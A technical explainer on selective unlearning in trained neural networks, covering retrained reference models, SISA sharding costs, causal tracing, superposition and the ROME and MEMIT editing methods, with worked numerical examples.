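# Selective unlearning of specific knowledge in trained neural networks

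## What it means to remove knowledge from a trained network

Selective unlearning is the attempt to remove specified knowledge from a trained neural network while leaving its other abilities unchanged. It belongs to a wider field, machine unlearning, which began with the question of how to withdraw one person's data from a model that had already learned from it. In a database, this is as easy as deleting a row, but training a neural network blends the effects of all its examples into one large set of numbers. There is no clean way to pick out the numbers that hold a particular customer's address and nothing else.

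Privacy was the original motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Researchers have often taken the article to cover models trained on that data as well, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, regard that reading as very much open to debate. Copyright is another motive, and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, mention the lawsuits that several newspapers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, because of what a user might do with it, even though nobody has asked for its deletion. Outdated facts are a slightly different case, because the model's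 owner usually wants to replace the old answer with a new one. Model editing does this through a small, computed change to selected weights, whereas unlearning doesn't require a new answer.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. The resulting values for a particular input are called activations. Activations change with every input while the weights stay the same, so any knowledge in the network's output that doesn't come from the input must be stored in the weights.

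Training starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. For a language model the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in some text, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Gradient descent then moves every weight $w$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

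$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small constant. Pretraining repeats this step over a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each token has a vector of activations, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole stack. Every block reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. A block has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "she" can include information from a name three sentences earlier. The MLP layer then processes each position separately by expanding the vector, applying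 a non-linear function and shrinking the result back to the original size.

Gradient descent also makes removal hard. An example used early in training changes the weights, which affects every later update. Subtracting the example's own update would leave these later effects in place. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, add that training is random in several ways, such as the order of the examples, and that there is no efficient way to measure how a single example affected a deep network's weights.

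### An example, a fact, a topic or a capability

A removal request may target a single training example, such as a medical record or news article, or a fact, such as where someone was born, however it is worded. It may also target a topic, meaning everything about a person, a series of novels or a branch of virology, or a capability, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that most work deals with particular text sequences. When a request concerns a whole person or book, researchers usually write or generate texts about that subject and use them as the sequences to remove. The result then depends on how well those texts cover the subject.

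Researchers can also target capabilities, although these are the hardest targets to match to a list of documents. Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, a method for removing a language model's learned use of selected software tools. When its developers deleted 20% of the tools, one model's performance with those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its performance with the others barely changed (73.1 before, 73.3 after).

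Removing a document from a model's training data may not remove the facts in it, because other documents can contain the same facts. Suppose a newspaper demands the removal of its report on an earthquake in Tokyo, and Wikipedia describes the same earthquake in other words. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DUSK*, built a controlled version of this case from 120 invented professors and five documents in different styles. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has a further twelve to itself. They trained one model on all five documents and another on only four, then scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. On facts found only in the missing document, the first model scored 83.8 and the second 5.2. On the shared facts, they scored 98.6 and 98.3. That outcome should satisfy the newspaper, but not a person who wanted a home address forgotten.

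A fact can also survive when no remaining text states it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a stricter goal, *deep unlearning*, which requires that the target fact cannot be deduced, under a given set of rules, from the facts the model retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still work it out if it knows who their parents are.

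Wang and colleagues chose 100 facts of this sort for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and measured how far unlearning weakened the chains of other facts that support them, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (every chain broken). With one fine-tuning method on Gemma, unlearning the target facts alone scored 0.387. Unlearning all the supporting facts as well raised the score to 0.999, but the model then gave the same answers as before to only 19.6% of questions about nearby facts, against 92.6% after unlearning the targets alone. The researchers also tried a compromise that treats facts as links in a graph. It removes enough links to break every chain the search found, choosing the set in which the model has the least total confidence. This scored 0.583 and kept 84.4% of the nearby answers. The measure is based on the links and does not test whether the model would make the inference,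 so it may overstate how much is recoverable in practice. Still, the trade-off looks hard to avoid. Removing a fact in the strict sense requires giving up some other true and harmless facts, and someone has to choose which.

### The retrained reference model

Researchers judge whether removal has succeeded by comparing the resulting model with one that was never trained on the removed data. The training data $D$ consists of the forget set $D_f$, which is to be removed, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. In practice, "retain set" often means only a sample of what the model must keep, used for training or testing. A training algorithm $A$ turns data into weights, so the original model is $A(D)$. The retrained reference model is $A(D_r)$, produced by running the same algorithm from scratch without the forget set.

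Exact unlearning is any procedure whose output has the same probability distribution as $A(D_r)$. The definition compares distributions because two training runs on identical data end in different weights, so even retraining could not meet a requirement of identical weights. Approximate unlearning relaxes the requirement that the distributions be the same. Stricter versions come with a proof, under stated assumptions, that the two distributions are close. For language models there is usually no proof, and researchers instead test whether the unlearned model behaves like the reference model or some substitute for it. Such tests can leave open whether the knowledge has been erased or only suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold it but ordinary use does not bring it out.

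Bourtoule and colleagues explain that differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence a model during training, does not remove the need for unlearning. The limit is always above zero, and an algorithm that set it to zero for every example could not learn anything.

The reference model is a good standard for removing training examples but a doubtful one for the other targets. In the experiment with the invented professors, it still had the shared facts, as it should. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a particular phone number might still produce it, having learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. When the target is a topic, it is not even clear which data to leave out of the reference model's training. Someone who wants to remove Spiderman from an image generator can delete the copyrighted pictures, but must then decide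 whether to delete photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, and a broad enough deletion would include comic books and spiders.

Qiu and colleagues note that fully retraining a language model is generally infeasible because it is expensive and outsiders don't have access to the training data. Facts about invented professors are appealing largely because researchers can add them in a short fine-tuning run, which is cheap enough to repeat without those facts.

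### What one deletion costs

Much of the early work looked for ways to get the reference model, or its equivalent, with less computation than full retraining. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, although work on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, had dealt with a similar problem under the name "decremental learning". *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes their method as placing a small number of sums between the training data and the learning algorithm. For example, if a spam filter only counts how often each word occurs in spam, a message can be deleted by subtracting its words from the counts. This works when the algorithm fixes in advance which statistics it will compute from the data. Gradient descent does not, since each update depends on the weights that all the earlier updates produced.

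Bourtoule and colleagues got around this by limiting how far an example's influence can spread. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into $S$ shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. With a million examples and no shards, deleting one example means retraining on the other 999,999. With 20 equal shards, only one model was trained on the deleted example, so the operator retrains that model on the 49,999 examples left in its shard.

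Slicing saves a little more. The operator divides each shard into $R$ slices, trains on the first, saves the weights, trains on the first two, saves again, and carries on until the whole shard is in use. After a deletion, training restarts from the last saved weights that predate the example's slice. Averaged over all the places where the example might lie, the cost as a fraction of training the shard without slices is

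$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

With 50 slices, that comes to 0.673, which reduces the work to the equivalent of about 33,700 examples, or roughly a thirtieth of full retraining. More slices barely help, because the late steps use the most data and almost every deletion means repeating them.

So much for one example. Now suppose that the target is a fact, and that it stands in $K$ documents scattered at random over the shards. If the operator deletes all of them in one batch, the expected number of examples to retrain on, with $N$ examples in total and leaving slices aside, is

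$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K$$

With 20 shards, removing one document takes about 5% of the computation of full retraining, removing ten takes about 40%, and removing sixty takes about 95%. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the gain disappears at around three deletions per shard. A well-known fact may appear on thousands of web pages, far more than this limit. Using more shards would postpone the problem, but each model would then learn from less data, and in their experiments accuracy on simple tasks already fell by more than five percentage points above 20 shards. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA with 20 shards made retraining only 1.36 times faster and lowered accuracy by 19.45 points (counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the top five guesses).

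The calculation also assumes that someone has found all $K$ documents, including those that only imply the fact. SISA must be in place before training begins, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training pipeline and far more storage. Qiu and colleagues found that existing versions for language models mostly apply to further training of a finished base model. Their guarantee therefore covers only what the model learned in that later stage, not what it learned in pretraining.

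### From training data to whole systems

With exact methods out of reach, researchers working on language models turned to changing the trained weights directly. Lizzo and Heck begin their account of these methods with Jang and colleagues, who in 2023 reversed the usual training step to increase the loss on the unwanted text. Meanwhile, the field's aim widened. Bogen and colleagues observe that "unlearning" now also covers attempts to keep certain content out of a model's outputs, including filters that leave the model unchanged, and they doubt that some of this deserves the name.

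Xu and colleagues, whose survey runs to August 2026, define the field broadly as removing the influence of a target, which need not be training data, while preserving other capabilities. For each study, they ask what it set out to remove, which parts of the system it covered, where in those parts the information could be, what the method changed, and what conclusions the tests support. Where the information could be has become a more pressing question because a deployed language model is often one of several components in a system. The system may also retrieve documents from a store, cache answers or, when the model works as an agent, save notes to a long-term memory. A user's old address can pass from a stored record into a summary of that user's profile and then into a cached reply, and changing the model's weights removes none of these copies.

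Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which testers planted invented secrets in 50 long chat histories, deleted the original records and then tried to extract the secrets from the agent's memory. On a scale where 0 means that nothing was extracted, the worst-affected part of the memory still scored 0.20 with Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini, because summaries of the deleted records had survived. Regenerating the summaries roughly halved the leak, and purging records and summaries together reduced it to zero, though nobody tested whether the secrets came back in later use. The opposite failure occurred in a medical question-answering prototype that combined changes to the weights with deletion from memory. The memory returned none of the deleted items, but the system still answered 73% of the targeted questions correctly.

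## Where facts are stored in a network's weights

A fact is easiest to remove if its storage is localised, meaning that it sits in a few weights that do little else. Storage is distributed if the fact depends on many weights, or on weights that also serve other knowledge. These two conditions often occur together, but they affect unlearning differently. A fact spread over a million weights with no other purpose would be easy to delete once someone had found them all. A fact held in ten weights that also served a thousand other facts would be harder to delete, because changing those weights could damage the other facts.

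When researchers say that a fact is stored in a certain part of a network, they may mean that they can read the fact out from that part, that the model's answer depends on it, or that changing it changes only this fact. Readers can easily take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Researchers often look for a fact by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) used probes to predict an athlete's sport from activations at different layers. A successful probe shows that the information has reached that layer, but an earlier layer may have supplied it, and the network may not use it. Researchers can also convert the residual stream at some layer into a score for every token, as if that layer were the last. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) did this in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* for GPT-2 XL, a 2019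 model with 1.5 billion weights. With the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 3. The early "Seattle" disappeared when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence, so it had probably come from a link between "downtown" and "Seattle" and depended little on the Space Needle.

To test whether an answer depends on a particular part of a network, researchers alter that part and check whether the answer changes. An answer can depend on many parts that don't store the fact. For example, scrambling the first layer would ruin the answer to a question about the Space Needle, along with every other answer. Selective unlearning requires a stronger claim, that altering the part affects only the target fact. Researchers test this with reworded questions and questions about neighbouring facts.

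### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

The search for facts has centred on the MLP layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that the formula for such a layer is almost the same as that for a key-value memory, which compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns a blend of the values whose keys match. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

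$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token. Neuron $i$ has incoming weights $k_i$, its key, and outgoing weights $v_i$, its value. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points in the same direction as the key, and the non-linear function $\phi$ reduces poor matches to roughly zero. The result determines how much of $v_i$ the layer adds to the residual stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

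In this view, keys match patterns in the text and values raise the probability of the tokens that tend to follow. For instance, some neurons might respond to "Space Needle" and have outgoing weights that raise the probability of "Seattle".

Benz and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea. In the per-neuron version, each neuron is one entry in the memory, so switching off the right neurons would delete a fact. In the per-layer version, the key is the pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, and the matrix of outgoing weights turns that pattern into a value. No neuron is then dedicated to a single fact, and deleting a fact means changing the value the matrix produces for one pattern.

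*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) links facts to individual neurons. It scores each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its usual value and adding up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds along the way. Neurons that score highly across many prompts for the same fact are its "knowledge neurons". Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. The tests used fill-in-the-blank sentences, but the paper notes that models can also express knowledge in less direct ways.

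In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. Using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", they traced grammatical number in BERT, an older language model, to two neurons, one for "this" and "that" and the other for "these" and "those". Their version of the search adjusts a threshold until two to five neurons remain, so the small number is partly a product of the procedure. Changing the activity of these neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed which answer was most probable.

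Their other tests check whether an edit to a fact extends to equivalent statements. A model edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". An edit to what a dentist does for a toothache should also change the model's answers about tooth pain. Edits to MLP layers did poorly on both tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that these layers hold "token expression patterns", which fall short of knowledge.

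The grammar result is weaker evidence than it may look, because a layer could hold both grammar and facts. The failed edits are a more serious problem for unlearning, because they suggest that what people count as one fact may be several associations in the weights, one for each direction or wording. Removing only one would cause under-forgetting, because the fact would still be available through the others.

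### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a way of finding the layers and tokens at which a model recalls a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The procedure runs the model repeatedly:

1. In the clean run, the researcher enters the prompt as it is and saves all the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
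2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers carry on from there.

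The researcher repeats the restored run for every token and layer, which produces a map of where a clean activation brings the answer back. The effect of each restoration is

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Dividing this by the whole drop, $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$, gives the share recovered. For example, if one restoration raised the probability to 0.4, it would have recovered 0.399 of the 0.922 drop, or 43%.

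Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of MLP layers at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

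Meng and colleagues then froze the MLP layers at their corrupted values, so that restoring an activation could not change these layers' outputs. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, but it still had an effect when attention was frozen instead. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up the subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one such MLP layer.

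Causal tracing intervenes on activations, so it gives only indirect evidence about weights. It also locates facts imprecisely, because restoring a single MLP layer is usually not enough to bring the answer back, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, often ten. A component may also have a large effect because it extracts a fact that an earlier layer looked up. *Mechanistic Unlearning* argues that the lookup is the better target for robust removal. If only the extraction changes, the fact remains in the residual stream, and an attacker may find another way to extract it.

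### Superposition

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes the per-neuron account less attractive for unlearning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on features, the properties of the input that a network represents. It treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations, which has one dimension per neuron. In superposition, a network represents more features than this space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activity along one registers slightly on others.

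"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

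To calculate the interference in the pentagon, let the five directions be (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). To read a feature, the network multiplies the activation vector by that feature's direction.

| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
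| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, a non-linear function that discards readings up to 0.31 gives the right answer. When features 1 and 3 are both present, feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is absent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls these cases alternating and simultaneous interference, and explains why simultaneous interference, the harmful case, matters little for rare features. If two independent features each occur in 1% of inputs, exactly one is present in about 2% of inputs, and both are present in 0.01%. Most facts are rare in this sense, since few sentences concern, for example, both the Space Needle and the boiling point of mercury.

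Suppose someone deletes feature 1 by removing its direction, the horizontal one, from every activation. Activating feature 2 alone then gives a reading of 0.90 instead of 1, and activating feature 3 alone gives only 0.35. This is a small example of over-forgetting, which is damage to knowledge outside the target.

The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large network can hold far more features than it has neurons, with much less overlap between them. Elhage and colleagues also stress that it is unclear how much of the toy result carries over to real networks. There is some evidence of a related difficulty in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used a separately trained network to break Gemma's MLP activity into features. They found that changing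 one feature rarely changed the answer, because several features share a concept.

They also edited 500 facts, one at a time, and separately changed the network's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Counting only changes larger than those on control questions, 14.0% of the features involved in the new answer had strengthened, and 3.2% of those involved in the old answer had weakened. An edit may also change features that did not hold the original fact, so these figures do not measure how widely the fact was spread.

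### Tracing a fact and changing it

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing shows the largest effect. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at various layers. At layer 6, the standard place for ROME in this model, the correlation across facts between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

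Almost all of these edits worked (the average score was above 96% at every layer except the last), which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on reworded questions or neighbouring facts, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried erasure, in which the edit lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. Across all the variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

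They suggest the reason is that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what another contributed. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, found something similar for new facts. They taught invented facts to Llama 3.1 8B by training small sets of added weights in the early, middle, late or all layers. Training across all layers worked best, and the model then answered 89.6% of direct and reworded questions correctly. When training was limited to one group of layers, the late layers did best, although tracing usually identifies layers nearer the middle.

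Overriding an outdated fact is enough to correct it but may not be enough to unlearn it, because the original association may remain in a layer that the edit did not change. Hase and colleagues measured erasure by the model's output, which is not enough to distinguish an erased fact from an overridden one.

The traced layer can also change with the prompt's wording. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two wordings of the Space Needle fact gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples from a software demonstration, and Benz and colleagues add that the traces tended to fall in the same region of the network. Still, the variation makes it hard to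 defend a claim that a fact is stored in one particular layer.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) provides a more systematic comparison. These models start with a blank answer and fill it in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through two such models and compared the success of the edits with the tracing effect at the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded.

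Poor tracing probably does not explain Dream's result. Park and Jo also located facts by switching off MLP layers and by a gradient-based score, and in Dream each method had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing. The high figure for LLaDA is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. Park and Jo instead averaged over many facts to find which layers work best in general. Tracing may therefore help to choose a region of a model without helping to choose a layer for each fact.

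### How much attention layers hold

Editing methods mostly change MLP layers, so any facts stored in attention layers would survive the edit. The evidence on how much attention stores is mixed. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the freezing test for 100 people and other named subjects, and found cutting out the MLP layers reduced the tracing effect far more than cutting out attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and found the usual MLP effect in the middle layers, but also a strong attention effect in roughly the first five layers. They warn that editing only the MLP layers may leave outdated knowledge behind.

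Park and Jo saw an early attention effect in the same Qwen model and in Dream, which began as a copy of it, but did not report one for LLaDA or Llama 3, so the effect may depend on the model family. The effect also may not mean that attention weights store facts. A name such as "Space Needle" covers several tokens, and attention has to combine them before an MLP layer can look anything up. Restoring attention would then help the model recall the fact even if the attention weights held no facts.

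*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) gives some support to this division of labour. It reports an experiment that copied activations between runs in different languages, covering 20 combinations of five languages. The effect of the MLP layers was nearly the same for every combination, while the effect of attention varied. This is consistent with MLP layers storing facts independently of language and attention directing information in ways that depend on the language.

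Attention weights can take in new information. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) wrote new material into existing weights and measured how much they absorbed for a given budget. The attention weights scored 117, the full MLP layers scored 118, and the outgoing MLP matrix alone, which is the part that ROME edits, scored 72. These results show where information can be stored, which may differ from where pretraining stored it. Still, an unlearning method that checks only the MLP layers could miss some of the target knowledge, especially if the model learned it during later fine-tuning.

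### Does distributed storage rule out selective removal?

These findings invite a general argument against selective unlearning:

1. Each fact depends on many weights.
2. Most of those weights also serve other knowledge.
3. Changing a weight affects everything that depends on it.
4. Therefore no change to the weights can remove one fact and leave the rest intact.

The claim that facts are spread out has fair support, since tracing points to a range of layers. The spread differs between models. Park and Jo compared LLaDA and Llama 3 on facts that the models recalled with similar confidence, and found that the peak tracing effect in LLaDA was only 18% to 57% of that in Llama 3. This suggests that LLaDA spreads recall over more layers and tokens.

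Superposition also gives a reason to expect facts to share neurons. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that attribution methods pick out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts.

The weak point is the step to the conclusion. Changing one shared weight does affect everything that uses it, but changes to several weights can cancel out. Suppose that an MLP layer has two neurons. Fact A activates them at strengths 2 and 1, and fact B at strengths 1 and 2, so both facts use both neurons. To remove A, the layer must stop adding a certain vector $v$ to the residual stream whenever A comes up. Subtract $\frac{2}{3}v$ from the outgoing weights of the first neuron and add $\frac{1}{3}v$ to those of the second. The effect on each fact is

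$$\text{A: } \; 2\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}v\right) + 1\left(\tfrac{1}{3}v\right) = -v \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \; 1\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}v\right) + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}v\right) = 0$$

Fact A has lost its vector and fact B is unchanged, even though every weight they share may have changed. The result depends on whether the two facts produce different patterns of activity. ROME and related editing methods rely on an approximate version of this calculation.

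The trick does not protect a third fact that activates both neurons at strength 1. That fact would lose $\frac{1}{3}v$, and two neurons are too few to protect both it and B. In general, exact removal is possible if the target's pattern is not a weighted sum of the patterns to be protected. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for thousands of independent patterns, but a large model stores many more facts than that. Some interference is then unavoidable, and its size depends on how closely the target's pattern resembles the others, so closely related facts are likely to be the hardest to separate.

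Boglioni and colleagues tested the point in full-sized language models by deciding in advance where the information would go. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as phone numbers and driver's licences. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the weights in most of the network, choosing the weights individually at random. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. The personal details were therefore scattered across the network, among weights that also took part in general language learning.

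When the researchers used their knowledge of these weights to guide a simple gradient-based unlearning method, it removed the details well despite their scattered storage, and attacks designed to recover them had little success. The experiment only partly addresses the problem of sharing, because its design gave separate weights to the group of people to be forgotten and the group to be kept. Ordinary training does nothing to keep different people's details in separate weights.

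No one has a list of the weights that store a given fact in an ordinary model. Attribution methods can propose candidates, but comparing these methods shows only whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues studied models in which they had chosen the weights that held personal details. A classifier trained to recognise those weights from their values did barely better than chance (a score of 0.485, against 0.438). The researchers also ran leading unlearning methods on these models without supplying the locations of the weights. The methods did well on ordinary questions, but their changes mostly missed the weights that held the personal details, and attacks could bring the details back.

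## Editing a single stored fact

Model editing has two requirements: the edited model should give a new answer to one question and treat every unrelated input as before. Unlearning shares only the second. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, write the two goals as conditions on the changed model $f$. For an input $x$ with old answer $y$ and new answer $y^*$, they are

$$\text{editing: } f(x) = y^* \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } f(x) \neq y$$

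A model can meet the unlearning condition in unhelpful ways, for instance by naming the wrong city or producing gibberish.

### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues built ROME (rank-one model editing) on causal tracing. ROME changes the outgoing matrix $W$ of a single MLP layer. This matrix turns a key $k$ (the layer's pattern of activity) into a value $Wk$. Changing the Space Needle's stored location to Paris requires a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris".

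Meng and colleagues obtain the key by placing the name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the layer's activity at the name's last token. To find the value, they keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to search for a layer output that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

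The remaining step is to write the pair into $W$ with as little harm as possible to the pairs already there. Let the columns of $K$ be the stored keys and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. They look for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

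The standard technique is to add the constraint to the objective with a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the equation for the old weights, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this becomes

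$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The constraint then fixes the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. The factor $C^{-1}k_*$ determines how much the change affects other keys. $C$ is large in directions common among stored keys, so its inverse reduces the change in those directions. Nobody has a list of a model's stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

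For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and $W$ is the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. The key (1, 0) occurs four times among the stored keys and (0, 1) once, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The edit should make $k_* = (1, 1)$ return $v_* = (1, 0)$.

Here $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25. The gap $v_* - Wk_*$ is (0, −1), so $\Lambda = (0, -0.8)$ and

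$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (1, 0), as required. The common key (1, 0) now returns (1, −0.2), an error of 0.2, while the rare key (0, 1) returns (0, 0.2), an error of 0.8. An update that ignored $C$ would have shifted both by 0.5. ROME does less total damage because the common key counts four times, but its error on the rare key is larger. This tradeoff is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but less so for anyone who relies on the rare fact.

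Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on essentially all of the original prompts and on 96.4% of reworded ones. They also tested prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still correct. The model gave that answer the higher probability in 75.4% of these cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the false replacement did just as well on the original prompts but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

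### Many edits at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of all the new facts and $R$ the gaps between their desired and current values. The change to a layer's weights is then

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two formulas is that ROME imposes the new fact as an exact constraint, whereas MEMIT minimises the error on new and old facts together. With MEMIT, a new fact may therefore be only partly written. In practice, a constant multiplying $C$ sets how much the old facts count.

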